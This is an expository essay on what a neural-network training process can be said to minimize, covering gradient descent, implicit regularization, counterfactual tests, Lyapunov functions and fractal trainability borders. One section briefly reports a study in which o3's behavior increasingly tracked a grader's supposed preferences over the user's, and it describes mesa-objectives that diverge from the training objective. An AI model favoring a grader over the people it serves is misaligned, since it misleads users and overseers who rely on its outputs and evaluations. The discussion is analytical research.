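# Counterfactual robustness as a test of what a training process is minimizing

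## What does it mean to ask what training is really minimizing?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a programmer writes down a measure of error, called the loss, and an algorithm changes the parameters little by little so that the loss falls. People usually say that training minimizes the loss, because the loss is written in the code. Other functions can also fall during training, and some of them explain features of the result that the loss doesn't. Choosing between these descriptions requires some background on how training works.

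### Gradient descent

Let θ be the full list of parameters and Φ(θ, x) the network's output on an input x. In the standard setting (Chemnitz, Engel et al., 2025, *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*), there are N training examples, each an input x paired with its correct output y. The loss L(θ) is the average, over the examples, of some measure of the distance between Φ(θ, x) and y, often half the squared difference. A loss of zero means that the network reproduces every training answer exactly. We call L, the function the programmer wrote into the training code, the stated loss to distinguish it from the other candidates discussed below.

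The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent steps the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The arrow means "replace the old value with the new one", and η is the step size, or learning rate.

A "network" with two parameters is enough to show the rule at work. It computes θ₁ + 2θ₂ and is trained on a single example whose correct answer is 1. (The equation is a toy problem from Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*.) The error is r = θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 1, the loss is ½r², and the gradient is (r, 2r). Training starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1. The error there is −1, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (−1, −2), so the first step leads to (0.1, 0.2), where the loss is 0.125. The second step leads to (0.15, 0.3), where the loss is about 0.031.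 The error halves with every step, and the parameters approach (0.2, 0.4), where the loss is zero.

At a step size η of 0.3, every step in this example overshoots, so the error changes sign each time as it shrinks. Above 0.4, the error grows without limit. As η shrinks toward zero, the path approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Much of the theory is about gradient flow because it is often easier to analyze, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains. But real training takes finite steps, which have effects of their own.

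Real training also usually estimates the full gradient instead of computing it. At each step, stochastic gradient descent makes this estimate from a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples. Each estimate is slightly off, which adds jitter to the path, called minibatch noise. A random number generator picks the samples and usually the starting parameters (the initialization). The seed is the number that starts the generator, so the same seed gives the same draws. Hyperparameters are settings the programmer chooses beforehand, such as the step size and the minibatch size. A run is one execution of training with a fixed starting point, data, seed and hyperparameters, which together are its conditions.

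### Why the loss leaves the endpoint open

The point (0.2, 0.4) has a loss of zero, but so does every other point on the line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 1, including (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−3, 2). Many solutions exist because the two parameters have to satisfy only one equation.

Large networks are often in the same position. A network with D parameters and q outputs, trained on N examples, has to satisfy qN equations to fit its data perfectly, and Chemnitz and colleagues call the problem overparameterized when D is greater than qN. They cite a theorem that, for a smooth network function and all but a negligible set of possible datasets, the parameter settings with zero loss either don't exist or form a smooth surface of dimension D − qN. So if a network with a million parameters and one output can fit 10,000 examples at all, its perfect fits will typically form a 990,000-dimensional surface. Each of them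 is a global minimum of the loss, so we can know that training reaches a minimum and still know very little about where it ends up.

Different parameter settings can have the same loss even when a model doesn't have more parameters than equations, or when training doesn't bring the loss to zero. Zhao gives the example of a ReLU unit, a common building block that passes on its input when positive and outputs zero otherwise. If the weight leading out of the unit is doubled and the weights leading in are halved, the network computes the same function and so has the same loss.

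The starting point and the algorithm together determine which of the tied settings training reaches. In the toy problem, moving the start to (1, 1) makes the error 2, and the same rule leads through (0.8, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4) toward (0.6, 0.2), a different point on the line. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, prove that when the output is linear in the parameters and the loss is a squared error, gradient flow ends at the zero-loss point nearest to its start. In the toy problem, this happens because every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so the run takes the shortest way there. The algorithm produces this result, since the loss has no term for distance from the start.

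The endpoint also depends on how the weights are parameterized. Zhao writes each weight as the square of another number and runs gradient flow on those numbers, starting very close to zero. Each pair of weights has the same loss as before, but the weights now end close to (0, 0.5).

Regularization usually means a penalty that a programmer deliberately adds to the loss, for example to keep the parameters small. Implicit regularization is a preference among solutions that arises without such a penalty, from the algorithm, the initialization and the way the parameters enter the model. Researchers hope to express this preference as a function R, called an implicit regularizer. As Vardi describes it, whenever gradient flow reaches zero loss, it should do so at the zero-loss point where R is smallest. In the toy problem with plain weights, R is the distance from the starting point, so R changes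 when the starting point does. Chou and colleagues allow for this by defining an R that may depend on the initialization and the step size. They also doubt that a simple R always exists, particularly for nonlinear networks with many layers.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimizer (the update rule) changes what kind of solution a network reaches, as well as how fast it gets there. In one experiment, they used three optimizers to train small networks from identical starting parameters, each on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset in sequence. The network trained with the optimizer Shampoo ended up representing its inputs in fewer dimensions than the other two. They tuned each optimizer separately and stopped training according to test error, so the comparison doesn't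 hold loss exactly equal, but it does show that the update rule affects the finished network.

### One path, two descriptions

If the algorithm contributes this much, "training minimizes the loss" may be an incomplete description, and another function might describe training better. One candidate is a modified loss, the stated loss plus an extra term. Vardi reports that gradient descent with a small step size stays close to the path of gradient flow on this modified loss. The code computes the gradient of the stated loss, but the path it produces is close to a smooth descent of the modified one, which raises the question of which loss training is minimizing.

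Looking harder at the run will not necessarily help. Go back to the run that started at (0, 0) and consider a second function:

M(θ) = (5/2)[(θ₁ − 0.2)² + (θ₂ − 0.4)²]

M is a round bowl with a single lowest point at (0.2, 0.4), whereas the loss is a trough with a line of lowest points. But the two functions have the same values at three points: 0.5 at (0, 0), 0.125 at (0.1, 0.2), and about 0.031 at (0.15, 0.3). Their gradients match at those points too. Gradient descent on M with the same step size would have produced the same run, and no measurement of the parameters along the way could reveal which function was in the code.

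The two functions differ only in directions that the run never took. M curves along the floor of the trough, where the loss is flat, but the run went straight down the side. In linear problems with more parameters than equations, every run of gradient descent likewise leaves some directions unexplored, because its steps are always combinations of the training inputs. Adding to the loss a term that is zero along the run and grows in the unexplored directions gives a different function with the same run.

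Mathematicians who study differential equations call this an identifiability problem. *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) examines when one observed path is enough to determine the linear system behind it. It builds on a theorem by Stanhope and colleagues that the path determines the system only if it does not stay inside a proper invariant subspace, meaning a smaller flat slice of the space that the system never leaves once inside. Gradient flow in the toy problem is a linear system if positions are measured from the endpoint, and its straight path lies in a one-dimensional slice, so it fails the condition. The paper also finds that almost every randomly drawn system is identifiable in principle, but that almost all of them become unidentifiable in practice as the number of dimensions grows. Neural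 networks are not linear systems, so these results apply to them at best approximately, for instance close to a minimum, where a quadratic function approximates the loss well.

A second run from a different starting point can distinguish the loss from M, which a closer look at the first run could not. From (1, 1), gradient descent on the loss ends at (0.6, 0.2), while gradient descent on M would again head for (0.2, 0.4). An observer who saw both runs could rule out M as the function whose gradient the algorithm follows. However, M still drops from 2.5 to 0.5 along the second path, even though the path does not follow M's steepest slope. Someone who checked only whether M goes down would have no reason to reject it, so the conclusion depends on whether "descending" a function means following its gradient or only lowering its value. Cruder candidates such as −θ₁ fail even the weaker test.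 That function falls during the first run, as θ₁ climbs from 0 to 0.2, but rises during the second, as θ₁ drops from 1 to 0.6.

### The objective of the process and the goals of the model

"What is it really minimizing?" can be read as a question about training or about the finished network. Whether a trained chatbot aims to help its users or to get high scores is a question about the network, and it is separate from what training minimizes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. Its simplest example is a bottle cap. A designer optimized the cap's shape to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does not optimize anything.

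"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term base objective for the criterion by which the training algorithm selects among possible networks. If the resulting network itself searches through plans or outputs according to some criterion, that second criterion is its mesa-objective. A network may well have no mesa-objective, and if it has one, it can differ from the base objective. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door happens to be red may learn to pursue red objects, even though training selected for reaching doors.

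*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests the model's side directly. It trains two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents say that the grader, which scores the model's outputs, rewards a certain feature (a style of writing code, for example) while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The paper then compares how often each copy's output shows the feature. It repeats this at several points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and finds that behavior tracked the grader's supposed preference more strongly late in training than early on. This finding concerns what the model does given certain information, and would hold whichever function best described the path of the parameters during training.

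The question of what training minimizes is about the process alone, and it arises even for a network with no goals, like the two-parameter one above. It also bears on Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that the base objective in machine learning is the loss function the programmers specified. Functions like M and the modified losses cast doubt on that assumption.

One proposed counterfactual test identifies the true objective of training as the function that training would still decrease if the starting point, data, seed and hyperparameters had been different. On this view, a function that decreases only under the conditions of the actual run describes that run rather than what the process is minimizing.

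## How does the counterfactual test work, and does it single out one function?

Let c be the conditions of a training run. A candidate is a rule F that assigns each c a function F_c of the parameters. The candidate passes the test on a set of conditions if training descends F_c under every c in the set.

The candidate has to be a rule for computing a function from the data, because the stated loss changes with the data. In the toy problem from the previous section, the loss is ½(θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 1)², where 1 is the correct answer. If the correct answer changes to 2, gradient flow from (0, 0) ends at (0.4, 0.8) instead of (0.2, 0.4). Along the way, the old loss falls from 0.5 to zero and then climbs back to 0.5. This isn't evidence that training fails to minimize its loss, because the code now contains a different loss. The rule "half the squared error on whatever data the run uses" passes the test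 in both cases.

The test's result also depends on the set of conditions. If the set included step sizes above 0.4, where the error in the toy problem grows, the test would rule out the stated loss too. For now, we keep the steps small and vary mainly the starting point, which is enough to show what the test can and can't do.

### Three meanings of "descend"

Weak descent requires only that F_c decrease over the course of training, by any route and not necessarily at every step. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) call a learning rule effective if the loss is lower after some fixed period than before it, which allows for temporary increases. They point out that if this holds throughout training, the loss averaged over such a period falls steadily.

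Direction match is a stronger requirement. Every training step must be a positive multiple of −∇F_c(θ), the direction in which F_c falls most steeply. Gradient descent meets this requirement for the stated loss by construction, as long as it computes the full gradient.

Endpoint selection concerns only where training ends up. Among solutions with the same stated loss, training must reach the one where F_c is smallest. Researchers usually mean this when they propose an implicit regularizer.

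A candidate can pass the test under one reading and fail it under another. The table shows how three candidates do in the toy problem when gradient flow starts from each point that isn't already a solution. M is the bowl from the previous section, with its lowest point at (0.2, 0.4).

| Candidate | Weak descent | Direction match | Endpoint selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated loss | passes | passes | no verdict, since all solutions tie |
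| M | passes | fails | fails |
| Squared distance from the starting point | fails | fails | passes |

The squared distance from the starting point is zero at the beginning and grows for the rest of the run, with training always moving in the direction that increases it fastest. Yet the run ends at the solution closest to the starting point. Training follows the gradient of the stated loss downhill throughout, but every solution has the same loss. So someone who says training minimizes the loss and someone who says it minimizes the distance from the start may not disagree, but only mean different things by "minimizes".

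### A "true objective" that fails

The test has no single source, but one blog post comes close to it. Edouard Harris (2020), in *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, asked what gradient descent is truly optimizing for and answered that it isn't the loss. He starts from the observation that gradient descent stops moving only when all the slopes are zero. This happens at the lowest point of the loss, but also at local minima, at saddle points (low in some directions and high in others) and even at maxima. The losses at these points differ, but the algorithm will rest at any of them. The updates also get smaller in proportion as the slopes do. Harris therefore proposed that the true objective is the total size of the slopes:

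G = Σⱼ |∂L/∂θⱼ|

To illustrate, he imagines two runs that differ only in their starting points. One ends at the global minimum of the loss and the other at a worse local minimum, but G reaches zero in both. On his account, gradient descent does equally well at its true objective both times, and the designer gets a better network from one run as a side effect.

We can put G through the test with a loss that has a single parameter:

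L(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4

The graph of L has two wells, at −1 and 1, separated by a hilltop at 0. Its slope is θ³ − θ, so G is |θ³ − θ|. In a run that starts at θ = 0.8 and settles at 1, L falls from 0.032 to zero and G falls from 0.288 to zero. This run alone gives no reason to prefer either function as a description of what training minimizes.

From θ = 0.1, training again settles at 1, and L falls from 0.245 to zero. But G first rises from 0.099 to 0.385, at θ ≈ 0.58, before falling. L is nearly flat around its hilltop, so a run that starts there has to cross steeper ground to reach the bottom. Diakonikolas and Wang (2021), in *Potential Function-based Framework for Making the Gradients Small*, make the general point that where a function of one variable curves downward, any algorithm that lowers the function must increase the size of its derivative. An algorithm that descended G from θ = 0.1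 would instead climb to the hilltop, where G is zero.

Allowing G to rise temporarily isn't enough to make it pass the test from every start. From 0.1, gradient flow takes about 3.4 units of time to return G to its initial value, so G would pass if we compared its values 4 units apart. From 0.01, it takes about 6.9 units, and the time grows without limit as the start approaches the hilltop, so no fixed interval works for every start. If we compare only the first and last values, G does pass when training runs long enough, because it always ends at zero. But if we stopped the run from 0.1 early, at θ = 0.5, G would have risen from 0.099 to 0.375.

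Harris was aware that a result about one run might not carry over to another, and his post includes definitions to deal with this. He defines an optimizer's capability as the average change in its objective since the start, over an endless run:

C = lim (1/T) Σₜ [L(t) − L(0)], as T goes to infinity

He then measures alignment by dividing this quantity for L by the same quantity for G. Harris calls the human designer the base optimizer and gradient descent the mesa-optimizer, whereas Hubinger and colleagues use these terms for the training algorithm and the trained network. He calls capability or alignment robust under a perturbation (a change to the setup, such as a different dataset or initialization) if its value stays about the same. He treats generalization as a special case, in which the perturbation changes only the objective function.

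With the double well, the alignment between L and G is about 0.11 from θ = 0.8 and about 2.5 from θ = 0.1, so by Harris's standard it isn't robust to this change of starting point. But his definitions would miss the rise in G during training, because they average over infinite time, where only the starting and final values matter. Harris acknowledged this limitation in general terms and suggested a stronger notion of alignment that would also cover training before it settles. The counterfactual test is closer to that stronger notion because it requires the candidate to keep falling.

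In the comments on the post, Harris said that his form for G was wrong and that he was working on a correction. One commenter doubted the idea of a "real objective" and suggested looking instead for stable equilibria, which are resting points that the process returns to after a small push. The double well supports this suggestion. All three of its resting points have a G of zero, but a run that starts slightly away from 0 moves to one of the wells, while a run that starts slightly away from 1 returns to 1. Harris called the objection reasonable. He later wrote that he disagreed with around 20% of the post but still thought it a decent first attempt.

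### Candidates that survive

In the same exchange, Harris conceded that his objective was not unique, because one can multiply it by a positive number or add a constant. This ambiguity is harmless, since rescaled versions of a function can count as the same objective. But two functions that rank parameters differently can also both pass the test.

Take a loss with two parameters, L = ½(ax² + by²), where a and b are positive. Under gradient flow, x shrinks at the rate ax and y at the rate by. For any positive numbers p and q,

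d/dt (px² + qy²) = −2(apx² + bqy²)

The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at the minimum, so every function of the form px² + qy² decreases during training from any other starting point. Running training from more starting points therefore can't rule out any of these functions.

These functions are not rescalings of each other. If a is 1 and b is 100, the stated loss is 0.5 at (1, 0) and 50 at (0, 1), while 100x² + y² is 100 at the first point and 1 at the second. The two functions rank the points in opposite orders, but both fall in every run.

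Changing the data eliminates some candidates. If new data move the minimum to (1, 0), a run from (0, 0) will increase x² + y², so that function fails the test if we hold it fixed. But a candidate may depend on the data, just as the stated loss does. The rule "p times the squared horizontal distance to the minimum, plus q times the squared vertical distance" still passes, because it uses distances to the new minimum.

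The example is special in that x and y don't interact, but something similar holds for every convex loss. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Bansal and Gupta (2017), in *Potential-Function Proofs for First-Order Methods*, build several proofs on the distance between the current parameters θ and a minimizer θ*. For gradient flow, one line is enough to show that this distance never grows:

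d/dt ½‖θ − θ*‖² = −∇L(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≤ −[L(θ) − L(θ*)] ≤ 0

The equality follows from the chain rule. The first inequality holds because L is convex and so lies above its tangents, and the second holds because no point has a lower loss than θ*.

M passes weak descent in the toy problem for the same reason. The loss is convex, and M is a multiple of the squared distance to one of its minimizers, (0.2, 0.4). The squared distance to any other minimizer, such as (1, 0) or (−3, 2), would also pass. So infinitely many functions pass weak descent, each with its lowest point at a different minimizer, and most of those minimizers are not where a given run will end.

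None of this depends on infinitely small steps. *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026) proves that each step of a form of gradient descent lowers both a convex function and the distance to its minimizer. The functions it covers can curve more sharply where they are steeper, and the algorithm compensates by using a smaller learning rate there.

The Euclidean length of the gradient also passes the test on convex losses. Diakonikolas and Wang prove that it never increases under gradient descent if the function is smooth and the step size suits its curvature. Harris's sum of absolute slopes can fail the test even under these conditions. On the loss ½(3θ₁ + θ₂)² + ½θ₂², a step of size 0.05 from (−1/3, 1) changes the slopes from (0, 1) to (−0.15, 0.9). The sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 1.05, while the Euclidean length of the gradient falls from 1 to about 0.91.

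For mathematicians who study convergence, this abundance is useful. They call such a falling quantity a potential, and they choose whichever one gives the easiest proof. A survey of fast optimization methods, *Acceleration Methods* (2021), notes that many variants of the potential will do for gradient descent. Bansal and Gupta use mixtures of the form

a · [L(θ) − L(θ*)] + b · (distance to θ*)

with weights a and b that they adjust to the problem. Any positive mixture of two functions that fall will itself fall, so each pair of survivors brings infinitely many more.

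Nor can we separate these quantities by seeing which one training drives to zero. Suppose that the curvature of the loss lies between two positive numbers α and β everywhere. Write h for the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss, d for the distance to the minimizer and g for the length of the gradient. A set of course notes on optimization for machine learning, *Lecture Notes* (2019), shows that

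(α/2)d² ≤ h ≤ (β/2)d²  and  g²/(2β) ≤ h ≤ g²/(2α)

So if one of the three goes to zero, the other two must go with it.

### Lyapunov functions

Neural network losses are generally not convex, so distance to a minimizer or gradient length may fail the test for real networks, as G did in the double well. But a more general result guarantees that other functions will pass it.

A Lyapunov function is a function of a system's state that never increases as the system evolves. Mathematicians usually use such functions to prove that a system is stable. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of Complete Lyapunov Functions with Prescribed Orbital Derivative*, describe them as a generalization of energy in a system that dissipates it. A candidate that passes weak descent under gradient flow, without ever increasing, is a Lyapunov function for training.

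Such functions exist for almost any process. Giesl and colleagues consider systems that follow a differential equation with a fixed, smooth rule of motion. They build on an earlier proof that every such system has a Lyapunov function that falls strictly everywhere outside the chain-recurrent set. This set contains the resting points, the cycles and any other points to which the system could return with arbitrarily small nudges. The theorem doesn't require the system to have a loss or a designer. If the test requires only weak descent, the existence of a function that passes shows only that the process doesn't cycle.

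Giesl and colleagues also prove that one can choose how fast the function falls. On any closed and bounded region that avoids the chain-recurrent set, for any smoothly varying rate, there is a Lyapunov function that falls at that rate, such as exactly one unit per unit of time.

The simplest function with this property is F_c, the number of steps left until training converges. A run has converged when its updates drop below some small threshold. F_c decreases by one with each step for every starting point, dataset and hyperparameter for which training converges, so weak descent can't eliminate it. But the same would be true of any process that comes to a stop, and F_c doesn't explain why training leads to some parameters rather than others.

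The test can also fail to separate more natural functions. Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, gives the example of the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out in a body whose surface stays at zero. The squared temperature and the squared temperature gradient, each added up over the whole body, both fall with time. Both have simple formulas, and neither formula includes how long the body has left to cool. Observing more bodies with different initial temperatures wouldn't help us decide which of the two the heat flow is "really" minimizing.

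### Can stricter rules leave only one function?

One way to narrow the set of candidate functions is to require that a function's steepest downhill direction match the direction training moves. In the quadratic example, px² + qy² meets this requirement from every starting point only if p/q equals a/b, which leaves the stated loss and its rescalings. The requirement also rules out the bowls in the toy problem.

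Functions that satisfy direction match can still differ in important ways when the loss has several separate wells. For example, we can make the left half of the double well shallower by replacing L with ½L + ⅛ wherever θ is negative. The two halves still join smoothly at the hilltop, and the new function slopes the same way as L at every point. But its value is ⅛ at −1 and zero at 1, whereas L is zero at both. We can't determine from gradient flow whether training favors the right-hand well, because no run crosses between the wells. We could rule out the new function by also requiring step lengths to match, since its slopes on the left are half as steep as L's. Alternatively, we could look at noisy runs that do cross.

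A bigger problem is that most practical algorithms don't follow the exact gradient of the stated loss. Minibatch noise pushes individual steps off course, and momentum does so systematically by adding a portion of the previous steps to each new one. Feedback alignment, a method that neuroscientists find more plausible for brains, sends error signals backward through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. Shoji and colleagues trained a small network this way to recognize handwritten digits, and its loss rose at some steps but fell on average. If the test strictly required the directions to match, this method wouldn't count as minimizing the loss, even though people use it to lower the loss.

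For some processes, no function would pass the test. A point that moves according to dx/dt = −x − y and dy/dt = x − y spirals into the origin. Along the way x² + y² always falls, but the point moves at 45 degrees to the direction of steepest descent. A function whose steepest descent matched the point's direction everywhere would have to stay constant along the curves that cross the spirals at right angles. Those curves also spiral into the origin, so the function would have the same value everywhere. Shoji and colleagues discuss a broader class of linear systems in which some function always falls but the motion is not the gradient of any function.

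Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* that "steepest" also depends on how one measures distance between parameter settings. Bárta and Shoji and colleagues show that if we may choose the measure freely, nearly any smooth process that lowers a function counts as steepest descent on it. A match in direction is therefore meaningful evidence only if we fix the measure in advance. Here we use ordinary straight-line distance.

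Another repair is to require that we can specify the candidate without referring to the path of training. This is meant to exclude "time left until convergence", which we can normally compute only by running the algorithm and counting. The requirement also seems like good scientific practice, since a description read off from the outcome can't explain it.

A rule against referring to the path applies to descriptions rather than functions, so it can allow a function under one description and exclude the same function under another. In the toy problem, gradient flow shrinks the error r = θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 1 at a rate of 5r. The time left until |r| falls to a threshold ε is therefore (1/5) ln(|r|/ε) = (1/10) ln(2L/ε²). This formula contains no reference to a path, and it increases with L, so "time left" is the stated loss on a different scale.

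Applied strictly, the rule would also exclude candidates that researchers have good reason to study. Kreisler and colleagues found a quantity that falls steadily when gradient descent trains certain simple networks, but it is defined in terms of the solution that gradient flow would reach from the current parameters. A more lenient rule would allow anything we can compute from the conditions without running the training itself, but we would then have to decide whether solving the equations by hand counts as running it.

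The remaining repair is to require one fixed rule for all conditions. Without it, we could let F_c be a bowl around (0.2, 0.4) for the run from (0, 0), a bowl around (0.6, 0.2) for the run from (1, 1), and so on, adding a new bowl whenever a new run did not fit. We could not predict the next run from bowls chosen this way.

But the patchwork has a short summary: "the squared distance to the point where this run ends". That is one rule, and in the toy problem it passes under all three readings. Gradient flow travels in a straight line to its endpoint, so the distance falls, the direction matches and, of all the solutions, the endpoint has the smallest value. Nor does the ban on paths exclude it. If r₀ is the error at the starting point θ₀, the endpoint is

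θ₀ − (r₀/5)(1, 2)

which depends only on the start and the data. From (1, 1), where the error is 2, this gives (0.6, 0.2), as it should.

To exclude the moving bowl, we have to restrict what F_c may depend on. We could let it change with the data, as the stated loss does, but not with the starting point. That rule would also exclude the distance from the starting point, which correctly predicts the solution gradient flow will reach in every linear problem of this kind. Similarly, banning dependence on the step size would exclude the modified losses described by Vardi, in which the extra term grows with the step size. Chou and colleagues deliberately let their regularizers depend on both the starting point and the step size. So a rule strict enough to exclude the moving bowl can also exclude serious proposals before anybody has tested them.

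If we combine the strictest versions of these rules, the test singles out the stated loss for gradient flow, apart from rescaling and the relative depth of separate wells. But direction match from every starting point is practically the definition of gradient flow on L, so the test only recovers the function we used to set up the process. The test is more informative when the algorithm departs from gradient flow, for instance through large steps or noise, but then there may be no function that satisfies the strict rules.

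In a related problem, inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior, and varying the conditions can be enough to do so. Harris, in a later discussion of trained agents, cites a proof that an experimenter who can vary the environment at will, and see how the agent acts in each version, can recover the reward function up to rescaling. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions and assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Under that assumption, any two reward functions that differ by more than rescaling lead to different behavior in some environment, so an experimenter can distinguish them by choosing a suitable environment. Weak descent makes no comparable assumption. Every function of the form px² + qy² is compatible with the same path from every start, so more runs would not show which of these functions is being minimized.

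## Which variations of the training run should count?

In the double-well problem, Harris's function G fell throughout one run but rose at first in another. Whether a candidate function passes the test therefore depends on which runs we compare. Researchers can vary the starting point, seed, data, step size, batch size, optimizer or network. Some of these changes leave the stated loss unchanged, some replace it, and some make training fail.

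### What each variation can reveal

The starting point is the simplest thing to vary, because the stated loss is the same function wherever training begins. Varying it ruled out −θ₁ in the toy problem, where the loss is ½(θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 1)², but did not distinguish among the functions px² + qy² in the quadratic example.

Researchers often vary the starting point of training by changing the random seed, which changes the starting point's direction from the origin but hardly changes its distance. If each of a million parameters is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the starting point is almost always between 997 and 1,003 units from the origin. Even a thousand seeds wouldn't show what happens when training starts half as far out. To test that, researchers would have to change the scale of the initialization, which can affect the kind of solution training reaches.

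Because a candidate is a rule that gives a function for each dataset, new data can separate rules that agree on the old data. Suppose the candidate is that training minimizes the error on the true answer, whatever the label. If the true answer in the toy problem is 1 and the label is also 1, this rule and the stated loss give the same function, and changing the start or seed won't separate them. But if a clerical mistake turns the label into 2, training fits the label, and the error on the true answer returns to its original size, as the old loss did when we made the same change earlier. New examples with correct labels wouldn't have revealed the difference.

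Step size and batch size don't appear in the stated loss. Varying them can help show whether a feature of the result comes from the loss or from the way the algorithm follows it, but their effects overlap. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, work out how to change a language model's training settings together so that training follows roughly the same path. They use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's steps and slightly shrinks the parameters. When the batch size quadruples, their rule doubles the step size and adjusts several other settings. The best step size found at one batch size carried over to others only when they followed the rule. So a test could change half a dozen settings and still stay close to the original run, and passing it would then add little evidence.

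The shrinking, known as weight decay, is harder to classify. In plain gradient descent with weight decay of strength λ, the update is

θ ← θ − η(∇L + λθ)

Gradient descent on L with weight decay λ is exactly gradient descent on L + (λ/2)‖θ‖². We can therefore treat λ as part of the objective, so that changing it is like changing the data, or treat L as the objective and λ as one of the means of minimizing it. These two descriptions give different results. With λ = 1 and small steps, every run of the toy problem ends at (1/6, 1/3), where L is about 0.014. If the run starts at (0.2, 0.4), where L is zero, L rises and so fails weak descent, while the sum of the loss and the penalty falls from 0.1 to about 0.083.

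We could try to settle this by asking whether the programmer wrote the term into the loss or into the update rule. With AdamW, though, even the batch size can affect the implied objective. In a simplified model that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use, the average update is

θ ← θ − η(g/σ + λθ)

where g is the true gradient and σ is the amount of minibatch noise. The expression in brackets is proportional to g + λσθ, which is the gradient of L + (λσ/2)‖θ‖². Larger batches are less noisy, so quadrupling the batch halves σ, and with it the weight of the penalty. In the original version of AdamW, the step size doesn't multiply the weight decay term, and the same calculation gives a penalty weight of λσ/η. There, changing the step size changes the function too. So we can't sort settings into objective and means by their names alone, because the answer depends on the details of the update rule.

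If we change the optimizer, we may no longer be testing the same training process. Pascanu and colleagues found that optimizers differ in the solutions they reach, so a candidate objective may describe gradient descent correctly and still fail under Shampoo. Testing across optimizers can show that a preference for certain solutions comes from one update rule and not from the loss. But people design optimizers to lower whatever loss they are given, so the test favors the stated loss.

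Changing the architecture replaces the parameters. A function of two parameters is undefined for a network with three, so the candidate has to be either a rule that covers both networks or a function of their outputs. What counts as keeping everything else the same is also unclear. Under the scaling rules of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, doubling a network's width halves the learning rate of its hidden weights. A researcher could keep the learning rate fixed or adjust it by the scaling rule, and either could count as "changing only the width".

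### Runs that diverge

In the toy problem, a step of size η multiplies the error by 1 − 5η. At a step size of 0.5 the factor is −1.5, so the error grows and the stated loss fails weak descent. So does every other function that doesn't depend on the step size. A step of size 0.5 leads from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and a step of size 1/3, in a run that converges, leads from (0.5, 1) back to (0, 0). Any such function that falls during the first step has to rise during the second. Comparing values several steps apart doesn't help, because the same number of steps at size 1/3 always undoes the steps at size 0.5.

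A candidate that depends on the step size could avoid this by flipping the sign of the loss for step sizes above 0.4. But at exactly 0.4 the run alternates between (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.8) forever, and no function can keep decreasing as the run returns to the same points. So if all step sizes count, no candidate passes weak descent. The stated loss still passes direction match, but only by construction.

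Excluding diverging runs as failures would make the test uninformative. A failure here is a run in which the loss didn't fall, so if we drop all of those, the loss falls in every run that remains. Someone who favors G could just as well drop every run in which G rose.

To avoid this circularity, we would need a way to recognize failure that doesn't presuppose one of the candidates. We could drop runs in which the parameters grow without limit, but on the loss e^(−θ), gradient flow pushes θ toward infinity while the loss falls toward zero, so we would be dropping a successful run. We could instead keep only runs in which the updates shrink toward zero. In plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, this happens exactly when the gradient shrinks toward zero, so we would be choosing the runs in which G ends near zero. We could also drop only the runs in which the numbers become too large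 for the computer to store. This doesn't favor any candidate, but it keeps the run that alternates forever, and that run alone makes every candidate fail.

### An irregular border

The problem would be smaller if we could identify the diverging settings in advance. We can in the toy problem, because the border is a single step size, 0.4. Experiments on neural networks have found a much more irregular border.

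In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) repeatedly trained a small network with one hidden layer of 16 units, from the same start and on the same data, varying only the learning rates of its two layers. Each run lasted 500 or 1,000 steps and supplied one pixel of an image 4,096 pixels wide, colored blue if training converged and red if it diverged. He then zoomed in on the border about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time, and found that it was fractal, with new detail appearing across more than ten powers of ten.

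Sohl-Dickstein repeated the experiment with a different nonlinearity, with no nonlinearity, with minibatches and with a single training example. In a sixth version, the axes were the average value of the initial parameters and a learning rate shared by both layers. The border was fractal in all six. He was surprised that minibatch noise didn't blur the fine structure.

The fractal dimension of a border describes how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover it grows as the boxes get smaller. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, Torkamandi (2025) reported that the dimensions of Sohl-Dickstein's borders ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, and extended the experiment to a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. This one had only two layers and 95,973 parameters, and was trained with the Adam optimizer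 to predict the next character in passages from Shakespeare. Torkamandi again fixed the initialization and the data, and varied one learning rate for the attention layers (which combine information from different positions in the text) and another for the rest of the network. The dimension ranged from 1.54 to 1.98 depending on the part of the border. In one area it stayed between 1.96 and 1.98 at four magnifications.

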